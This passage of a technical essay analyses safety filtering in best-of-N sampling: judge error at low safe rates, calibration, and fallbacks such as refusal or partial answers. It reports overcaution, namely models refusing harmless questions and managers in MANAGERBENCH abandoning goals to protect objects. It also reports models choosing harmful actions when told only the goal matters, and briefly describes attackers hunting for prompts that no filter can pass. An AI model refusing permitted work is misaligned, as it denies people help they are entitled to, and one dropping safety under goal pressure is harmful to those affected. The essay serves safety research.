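Suppose p is 0.2 for half of all prompts and 0 for the other half. Sixteen draws will include a safe answer for 97% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% of prompts overall, and more draws cannot raise that overall figure above 50%. If p were instead 0.1 for every prompt, which is the same average, 16 draws would include a safe answer for 81% of them.

Success rates in mathematics vary similarly. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. At the measured solve rates, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

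Variation in p across prompts slows progress even without a group of hopeless prompts. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5, but the chance that N draws are all unsafe is 1/(N + 1). A 95% chance of a safe answer then takes 19 draws, instead of the 5 needed if p were always 0.5. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the general pattern for a common family of distributions. Halving the failure rate takes a fixed number of extra draws if p is the same for every prompt, but if p varies, the number of extra draws grows in proportion to the draws already made.

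*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) also provides direct evidence that safety varies by prompt. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and levels of randomness. Another language model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same label all 20 times. The labels varied especially often for copyright-related requests and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

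The pools that Wachi and colleagues drew support the same conclusion. In 1.6% of the cases where their system returned an answer from a pool of 256, no safe answer had passed the filter. If even 2% of draws for those prompts were safe and passed, a pool that large would almost always contain one.

### What a pass is worth when safe answers are rare

Suppose the judge passes 90% of safe answers and 2% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a passing answer is truly safe is:

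0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

| p | Safe answers that pass, per 10,000 draws | Unsafe answers that pass, per 10,000 draws | Share of passing answers that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. But at p = 0.01, the model writes 99 unsafe answers for each safe one, so even a judge with a 2% error rate passes more unsafe answers than safe ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves the same relationship for mathematical solutions, where the less often a model solves a problem, the larger the share of wrong solutions among those that pass the check.

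A bound by Wachi and colleagues shows how scarcity weakens a guarantee based on the judge's accuracy. For a single prompt:

unsafe share of passing answers ≤ e² / ((1 − τ)² × pass rate)

Here e is the judge's typical (root-mean-square) error, counting a safe answer as 0 and an unsafe one as 1. With e = 0.1 and a cap of 0.05, at most 2.2% of the answers that pass are unsafe if half the draws pass, and at most 22% if one in 20 passes. If only one in 100 passes, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

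### Why drawing until something passes does not help

For a system that picks at random among the passing answers, Iyengar's formula for success is a product of two factors:

P(returns a safe answer) = P(at least one answer passes) × P(a passing answer is safe)

The first factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. With p = 0.01 and the same judge, the results are:

| Draws | Nothing passes | Returns a safe answer | Returns an unsafe answer |
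|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| 100 | 5% | 30% | 65% |
| 299 | under 0.1% | 31% | 69% |

With 299 draws, the pool contains a safe answer 95% of the time, but the system returns one only 31% of the time. The extra draws mostly replace abstentions with unsafe answers. Ranking by quality can raise or lower that 31%, depending on which passing answers the reward model scores highest.

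When p varies between prompts, an answer that passes after many failures is less trustworthy than one that passes at once. In the earlier example with prompts at p = 0.2 and p = 0, if the system returns the first answer that passes, an answer that passes on the first draw is unsafe 17% of the time, while one that passes on the 20th is unsafe 83% of the time. By the 20th draw, the system has answered nearly all the prompts with p = 0.2, and most of the remaining prompts have no safe answers.

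In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in programming. They drew 200 programs for each task in a standard benchmark, took the first one that passed the usual tests, and checked it with a more extensive set. The share of returned programs that were faulty rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early. When the penalty for a faulty program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. With larger penalties, the best number could be zero.

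The same reasoning gives a minimum p for safety. If an unsafe answer does four times as much harm as a safe one does good, and returning nothing counts as zero, a passing answer is worth returning only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. With the judge above, p must be at least 0.08 for that.

A better judge would lower that minimum. For 95% of passing answers to be safe at p = 0.01, the judge could pass only about one unsafe answer in 2,000, instead of one in 50. Requiring approval from two judges that each pass one in 50 would achieve this if their errors were independent, but judges often make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts did not help on those problems, but it did help on a set of science questions.

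### How the rules respond to a poor pool

Removing C and D from the example pool leaves A, B and R. Feasibility-first selection now returns R, the only remaining answer within the cap. If the model has not sampled R either, both remaining answers exceed the cap, and the rule can only rank them or approve neither.

A rectified penalty with λ = 50 chooses C from the full pool, because C scores 5.5 and B scores 5. If C and D are removed, it chooses B, which scores 5 to R's 1, and it continues to choose B until λ reaches 117. Removing only C would also change the choice to B, since D scores only 4.

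B is the same answer in each case, but the weight needed to reject it depends on q*, the quality of the best feasible answer:

λ > (8 − q*) / 0.06

That comes to 42 when C is available, 67 when D is the best feasible answer and 117 when only R is left. A weight tuned on ordinary prompts can therefore be too low for prompts with few safe answers. If the pool contains no feasible answer, no weight is high enough, because a penalty only ranks the candidates and an infeasible one will still come first.

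This may be reasonable if the penalty reflects how bad the harm actually is. With a linear penalty of 20, B scores 4.8 and R scores 1, so B is the better choice once C and D are gone. But if the cap is a commitment, a penalty lets the system break it when good alternatives are missing. A budget for average risk has a similar effect. With a budget of 0.10, the system would mix B with R instead of with D, and return B 62.5% of the time, up from 57%.

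A tolerance based on the pool's own violations has the same problem, and it loosens most when the answers are worst. Evolutionary algorithms often set their starting tolerance this way. Suppose a selector sets ε to the median violation in the pool. In the full pool, the median is 0, and the rule returns C. Without C and D, the median is 0.06, so B counts as acceptable and wins. If every answer were as risky as A, ε would be about 0.50.

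Fan and colleagues describe another formula, from the C-MOEA/D algorithm, that sets ε to the average violation multiplied by the share of feasible solutions. ε then falls to zero when nothing is feasible, which avoids the worst case. But in the full example pool the formula gives 0.112 × 0.6 = 0.067, which is high enough that B is returned even though C and D are available. A fixed cap is safer for selection than either formula.

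### Spending draws where they help

Systems often draw the same number of answers for every prompt, which wastes draws on easy ones. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example with 50 draws for two prompts. Each draw succeeds with probability 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. With 25 draws each, the system almost always succeeds on the first prompt and has a 72% chance of succeeding on the second. If it starts with ten draws each and gives the other 30 to whichever prompt has had no success, its chance on the second rises to 87%.

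Their full method uses the first draws to estimate how each prompt's reward scores are distributed, then assigns each remaining draw to the prompt where it should raise the best score most. In tests with 12 pairs of language and reward models, it was competitive with splitting a 20% larger budget evenly among the prompts.

This method maximizes reward, so an operator should be careful about applying it to safety. Giving extra draws to prompts where nothing has passed puts them where a pass is least reliable. At p = 0.05, the judge in the earlier example would be wrong about 30% of the answers it passed. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) also describes how false acceptances become more likely on difficult prompts as the system draws more candidates. Its method draws candidates in small batches and uses a sequence of calibrated thresholds to control the risk.

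Stopping early is less risky. Iyengar notes that if a system chooses at random among passing answers, drawing more answers after the first pass cannot improve its result. In simulations on programming tasks, stopping at the first pass used 5% to 25% less computing with about the same success rate. Using the saved computing on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by only 0.56 percentage points on average, partly because no model could solve most of those tasks.

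The maximum number of draws therefore affects safety as well as compute. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an answer from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the models assign it similar probabilities. If it accepts nothing within R rounds, it abstains. A small R gives safer output but more abstentions, while with an unlimited R the system never abstains.

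### Making safe answers more common

Raising p, the probability that a draw is safe, from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one safe answer from 299 to 29. It also raises the share of passing answers that are safe from 31% to 83%, which extra draws would not do.

One way to raise p is to change the prompt. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tests a guard model that can issue a warning before the main model answers. The main model is then told to give a limited but helpful answer, explain the precautions and avoid inventing risks. The template in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) adds the relevant safety policies to the request and tells the model to check its proposed answer against them before deciding whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer.

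A system can also draw from both the ordinary and the cautious prompt. Suppose p, the chance that a draw is safe, is 0.01 with the ordinary prompt and 0.3 with the cautious one. Eight draws from each will include at least one safe answer 95% of the time, compared with 15% for 16 ordinary draws. The ordinary draws are included because one of them may be safe and less guarded than the cautious answers.

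Another way is to revise a draft that fails. In *PolicyMem* (2026), a second model rewrites the draft using the request and the text of the policies the draft appears to break. The original judge checks the new version, and any remaining violations guide the next attempt. After a fixed number of failures, the system refuses. The agent in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) can also refuse immediately if no change could make its proposed action safe, which avoids wasting attempts on a request that is itself harmful.

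Revision can help a lot when safe answers are rare. If 30% of revisions are safe, compared with 1% of fresh draws, then 95% of the revisions that pass the same judge are safe, compared with 31% of the fresh draws that pass. The 95% figure assumes that the judge catches unsafe revisions as often as unsafe first drafts. However, feedback from a judge may lead the model to remove what the judge detects without removing the harm. If 20% of unsafe revisions passed instead of 2%, only 66% of passing revisions would be safe. Wachi and colleagues warn that repeated refinement may amplify a filter's errors, though they did not test this. Checking the final version with a different judge is a sensible precaution.

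Switching to a stronger model raises the same concern. Iyengar found that on one set of programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. An operator who changes the model or the prompt should therefore measure the judge's error rates again.

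### Calibrating the number of draws with SAFER

An operator who does not know how p varies can measure how often a pool fails and set the number of draws accordingly. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, do this for question answering. Their constraint is correctness, not harm, and an answer counts as correct if it is similar enough to a reference answer. The method returns a set of answers instead of a single one:

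1. **Draw calibration answers.** For each of a set of questions with known answers, the system draws up to M answers.
2. **Count the misses.** For each number of draws s, it counts the questions with no correct answer among the first s.
3. **Allow for chance.** It calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate for new questions, using the Clopper–Pearson method. With no misses in 100 questions, for example, the 95% limit is 3.0%, because a higher true rate would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time.
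4. **Choose s.** It uses the smallest s with a limit no higher than the target, α. If even M draws cannot meet the target, it abstains.
5. **Filter the answers.** It discards answers that the model was too uncertain about. It sets the cutoff so that, when a question has a correct answer in the pool, the chance of discarding every correct one is at most β.

The final set lacks a correct answer if the draws contain none or if the filter removes them all. The stated guarantee is that, with 95% confidence in the calibration, the chance of this is at most:

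1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

With α and β both at 0.05, the limit on the miss rate is 9.75%. On TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, five models had average miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%. The reported spread around the highest average was 1.3 points, so individual runs could exceed the limit. Filtering also made the answer sets smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1, the average set shrank from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

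SAFER can abstain, unlike TRON, an earlier method that assumes enough draws will always produce a correct answer. With a target of 3% on TriviaQA, TRON's miss rate for one model was above 6%, while SAFER met its targets. Abstaining would also help with the prompts for which p is 0.2 or 0. Calibration would show that no number of draws can bring the failure rate below 50%, whereas an estimate based on the average p would put it below 5% after 29 draws. However, SAFER decides whether to abstain once for the whole target, so it does not identify which prompts are hopeless.

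An operator applying SAFER to harm would need people to label which calibration answers are safe. The guarantee would also be too weak, because a set with one safe answer may contain several unsafe ones, and the system still has to choose one. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) sets a more suitable target for robots that choose among several possible movements. It aims to limit the chance that a movement the robot carries out is unsafe, and the robot does nothing if it cannot meet that limit.

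Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAFER would need further work to handle a change in the kinds of questions. With a safety filter, an attacker may cause such a change deliberately by finding prompts where p is close to zero and submitting them repeatedly. Calibration on ordinary traffic would then greatly underestimate how often the pool contains no safe candidates.

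## What to return when nothing passes

If the model draws only A and B from the example pool, both exceed the cap and feasibility-first selection approves neither. The user is still waiting, or an agent is still halfway through its task, so the system has to do something. The operator can choose from six fallbacks:

| Fallback | Main risk |
|---|---|
| The least-violating candidate | The user receives an answer that failed the safety test, with no limit on how badly |
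| A fixed refusal | A legitimate request goes unanswered |
| A partial answer without the unsafe part | The rest may still help someone cause harm, or mislead a reader who doesn't know what is missing |
| A clarifying question | The user may lie, and an honest user loses time |
| Referral to a person | Nobody may be available in time |
| No action | Stopping halfway may itself cause harm |

### The least-violating candidate

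Taken literally, Deb's third rule gives the user B, a near miss that a search would only have used to produce the next generation.

The rule also doesn't limit how risky the returned answer can be. If the pool held A and an answer with a judged risk of 0.75, the system would return A, which is more likely unsafe than safe. The cap would block a harmful answer only when a safer one was available, so somebody looking for harmful answers would only need a prompt for which every candidate fails. The lowest judged risk in a pool tends to be an underestimate, so the returned answer is probably riskier than its judged risk suggests.

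### When an answer is worth releasing

The operator can instead ask whether a candidate is better than the fallback by enough to justify its risk. As with the linear penalty, let H be the harm of an unsafe answer in quality points. A candidate y is worth returning in place of a fallback f only if

q(y) − q(f) > H × (s(y) − s(f))

Suppose the fallback is the refusal R, with a quality of 1 and no risk. B gains 7 points over R and adds a risk of 0.16, so it breaks even when H, the harm from an unsafe answer, is 7/0.16, or about 44 points. If H is higher, the system should refuse rather than return B. For A, the break-even harm is only 8/0.60, or about 13 points.

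Few people can intuitively judge a harm of 44 quality points, so it may help to imagine 100 users who receive B instead of a refusal. If the judge is well calibrated, about 16 of them get an unsafe answer, and the operator has to decide whether the benefit to the whole group justifies those unsafe answers. It might if the worst they could cause is a mess on the kitchen table, but not if they could cause someone to produce a poisonous gas.

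The result also depends on how good the fallback is. If the operator replaces R with a fallback like D, with quality 4 and risk 0.02, B gains only 4 points for an added risk of 0.14, and the break-even harm falls to about 29. If H is 35, B is worth releasing in place of a bare refusal but not in place of the better fallback. Improving the fallback therefore makes the system safer as well as more useful.

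### The price that a cap implies

A cap implies a value for H even if the operator never chose one. Suppose a candidate gains G points over a fallback with no risk. The cap lets it through at a risk just below τ and blocks it just above. The release rule would switch at the same point if H were G/τ. With a cap of 0.10, the implied values are:

| Gain over the fallback | Implied harm of an unsafe answer |
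|---|---|
| 7 points (B) | 70 points |
| 4.5 points (C) | 45 points |
| 0.5 points | 5 points |

The same harm counts 14 times as much when the answer is excellent as when it is barely better than a refusal. If the harm should count for 50 points, the highest acceptable risk is 0.14 for an answer as good as B and 0.01 for the dull answer.

A defender of strict priority can reply that a penalty may reproduce a decision without being the reason for it. A pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription has not weighed the customer's offer against the value of the rule. Also, the people who benefit from an answer are often not the people it might injure, and a cap can express what the people at risk are entitled to expect, however much others would gain. On this view, the implied penalty can vary with the gain without inconsistency, because the gain was never supposed to count.

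This is a good defense of applying a cap without looking at quality, but it doesn't determine where to set the cap. An operator who chooses 0.10 instead of 0.01 accepts more unsafe answers, and the only good reason to do so is what users would lose under the stricter cap. Strict priority keeps that trade-off out of individual decisions, but the operator still has to make it when choosing τ.

### Inside the pool or outside it

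An operator can add the fallback to every pool or hold it back until the rule has approved nothing. With a refusal in the pool, feasibility-first selection always has something to return, as long as the judge passes the refusal. The refusal also beats any safe answer that is even less useful, such as an evasion with a quality of 0.5. (Safety Game builds the comparison into its scores, which measure each candidate against the fallback.)

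But a fallback refusal in the candidate pool is subject to the selection rule and its errors. Pure priority would return the refusal for almost every prompt, while a penalty with a weight of 50 would rank B above the refusal. If the reward model overrates refusals, the rule will select them over useful answers. The judge may also reject a refusal that repeats the dangerous request.

*DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the fallback outside the candidate pool. It scores each of the most likely next tokens by how far the answer would be from a list of forbidden concepts with that token added. If even the safest token scores below a threshold, the system stops writing and returns a fixed apology, which can't be outranked or rejected by a judge. A sensible compromise is to put the fallback in the pool with a quality score that the operator sets, and keep a copy outside in case the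 judge rejects everything.

In either case, the operator has to check that the fallback is safe. Suppose a user writes that they have mixed two household cleaners and feel dizzy. The judge may reject every candidate that discusses the gas, and a bare refusal would leave the user in danger. Testing the fallback on ordinary prompts would miss this, so the operator should test it on prompts for which no candidate passes.

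### Algorithms that may return no solution

Philip Thomas and colleagues formally allowed machine learning algorithms to return nothing. Their Seldonian algorithms must keep the probability of returning an unsafe solution at or below a level δ that the user chooses. If an algorithm can't find a satisfactory solution with the available data, it returns "No Solution Found". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that people can usually go back to an existing way of making the decision.

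Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the idea to language models. Here the algorithm decides whether to release a whole model, not a single answer:

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average harm below a limit.
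3. It runs the model on the test set and calculates an upper confidence limit on average harm. With m test answers, this is the mean cost plus t × (standard deviation)/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ.
4. It returns the model if the upper limit is low enough, and "No Solution Found" if not.

The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the upper limit is too low, which happens with probability at most δ. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, it never returned an unsafe model. This supports the guarantee fairly well, since 30 successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance if the true failure rate were above 9.5%. But every model passed the test, so the trials never used the fallback.

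The proof counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. An algorithm that always returned it would meet the guarantee, as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* points out, so the objective has to give that outcome a low value. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the practitioner may then go back to a base model. In their own comparison, GPT-4 judged the new model less harmful than the version without safety training in 85% of cases. An operator who went back to that version would be using a less safe model, even though the proof counts "No Solution Found" as safe.

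### A fallback that has to do better

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tests a fallback for simulated robots. The robot's control model proposes half a second of movement at a time. A filter runs the proposal in an exact copy of the simulation, and if it predicts a violation, such as knocking something over, it tries 15 alternatives. If all 16 movements fail, the filter also simulates lifting the arm, either straight up or up and away from the nearest object. The robot lifts its arm only if the filter predicts fewer violations than for any of the 16 movements. Otherwise, it makes whichever of the 16 has the fewest predicted violations, as Deb's third rule would.

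For one control model, the full filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 23.5 on another. Without the fallbacks, the share was 5.8 and 9.5 points lower than with the full filter. Trying the fallbacks as soon as the first proposal failed, without ranking any alternatives, came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter. For this model, the two fallbacks, both simple movements, therefore improved safety more than the 15 extra candidates did, although the robot used them in fewer than 2% of decisions.

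The comparison worked because the simulator's predictions were exact. Bolla also trained six models to predict violations. They were good at recognizing dangerous situations, but the five that received the candidate movements as input were barely better than chance at ranking those movements within one situation. A safety judge for text could have the same weakness, recognizing a dangerous prompt but not the safest of ten answers to it. An operator should test the judge on different answers to the same prompt before relying on the release rule.

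### What false refusals cost

A fixed refusal is easy to check, but it is a poor result for someone with a harmless question. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary examples and refusals of harmful requests, and varied how the refusals were written. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless questions that contain alarming words. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of each kind:

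| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock apology and explanation | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock apology only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

The questions were chosen to be confusing, so false refusals are probably much rarer in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests that training on stock apologies makes a model react to alarming words instead of the meaning of a request. An operator who trains on logs full of fixed refusals could have the same problem. The model would then write more needless refusals, and the safety judge would pass them.

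A safety system can also spoil a response that was already right. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a method of adjusting a model's internal activity that turned a correct answer about balloons into a refusal, and a correct refusal to help rob a casino into a step-by-step plan. Their alternative checks the model's first response and keeps it unless there is strong evidence against it. If there is, the system replaces the response with a fixed refusal or has the model write a new one.

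It also keeps the response when a prompt is too unlike the calibration data. This prevents needless refusals, but it is the wrong default where a mistake could be severe, because an unfamiliar prompt is a reason for caution there.

### Partial answers

OpenAI's training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* makes more use of partial answers. One example is a request for the electrical details of igniting a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered one version in full but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the figures but pointed the user to safety standards and offered to help plan a lawful display.

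The method teaches a model to choose among a full answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A full answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety gets a reward of 0.4, while a completely safe partial answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6. Useful alternatives count as helpful, so a refusal that offers them can get a higher reward than one that doesn't.

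OpenAI compared a model trained to refuse with a new model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's, and rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its helpfulness also rose in OpenAI's automated scores, especially on malicious requests, but those scores are weaker evidence because the scoring guide always gives a bare refusal the lowest grade.

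A selector can use the same idea by asking the model for a partial answer when nothing passes. The judge has to check this new answer like any other candidate. A more cautious option is to still refuse, but with a better refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering the model toward refusals that include an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Questions and referrals

A clarifying question is useful when the risk depends on who is asking. Suppose four fifths of the people who would receive B are careful adults, for whom its risk is 0.05, and the rest are unsupervised children, for whom it is 0.60. The average risk is 0.16, so B fails the cap. If the system asks people whether they are adults, it can give B to those who say yes and something simpler to the rest. The average risk for self-declared adults stays within the cap as long as the adults answer honestly and no more than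 40% of the children lie. A question is much less useful against somebody who wants to cause harm, because that person has a reason to lie, and it doesn't help when the information would be dangerous whoever receives it.

Referring a case to a person avoids relying on the user's word, but it takes time and staff. If a service handles 10,000 prompts a day and nothing passes for 2% of them, reviewers will have 200 cases a day, which is ten hours of work at three minutes each. Referral is therefore easier to justify for a few severe cases than as a general fallback.

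In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names harm minimization as one of five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. In selection, the boundaries work like a cap, while consequences call for something closer to the release rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should ask for clarification when needed or offer safer alternatives, so the principles don't treat refusal as the only response to a problem.

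### When doing nothing is harmful

A chatbot that returns nothing usually leaves the world as it was, but an agent may already have changed something. Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, and every candidate for the next step exceeds the cap. The best candidate has a 16% chance of losing orders, while stopping has a 20% chance. A system that applies the cap only to actions will stop, even though stopping is riskier. The release rule avoids this mistake if the operator includes the risk of stopping in s(f), and Deb's third rule avoids it if stopping is in the pool. Choosing the smallest violation is reasonable when every option breaks the constraint and one of them has to happen.

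Bolla examined 106 decisions in which all 16 of a robot's candidate movements were unsafe. Pausing resolved 42% of them, holding the arm still resolved 66%, and moving the arm first resolved 76%. An emergency stop would therefore have been the wrong response in many of these cases.

Too much caution can also make an agent ineffective. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the role of a manager who had to choose between a harmful action that met a business goal and a harmless one that missed it. In one set of scenarios, the harmful action would hurt people. In the other, it would damage only cheap, replaceable objects, and the benefit clearly outweighed the damage. Refusing to choose counted as a failure because a safe option was always available.

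| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |

None of the models that Simhi and colleagues tested in 2025 did well on both measures. The models that were most careful with people often gave up their goal in order to protect furniture. When asked which option was more harmful, however, the models broadly agreed with human raters. A model may therefore recognize that an option is harmful and still choose it, which is some reason to separate the safety judge from the selector.

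Separation may also help when instructions pressure the agent. After the researchers told the models that nothing mattered except the goal, Gemini avoided harming people in only 0.7% of the scenarios. An external cap would not change with the agent's instructions, although those instructions might still affect a judge that reads them.

The test has only two options, so it can't show whether the models would have asked a person or found a better plan. It also measures excessive caution, not the damage inaction can do. Bolla's pauses are more direct evidence of that damage, but they occurred only in simulation.

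### Choosing a default

The right fallback depends on how severe the harm could be, whether someone can undo it, and whether a person can step in before it happens. These defaults are reasonable starting points:

| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm, and a person can respond in time | Hold the answer or action and refer it |
| Severe or irreversible harm, and nobody can respond in time | Refuse and explain why; an agent should return to a safe state that the operator has already tested |
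| Moderate harm that depends on the user's situation | Ask a question, then draw new candidates |
| Moderate harm confined to details that the model can leave out | Give a partial answer after judging it again |
| Mild, reversible harm | Apply the release rule with a stated value of H |
| Stopping is also dangerous | Compare every option, including stopping, and choose the least harmful |

The least-violating candidate is the default only in the last row. For mild harms, it has to beat the fallback under the release rule, and it should include a warning if the user needs one.

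The operator should decide on an agent's fallback before the task begins, because the agent may have no safe place to stop once it has started. Some preparation can also make choosing a fallback easier. For example, if an agent copies a folder before deleting it, somebody can restore the folder if the deletion was a mistake.
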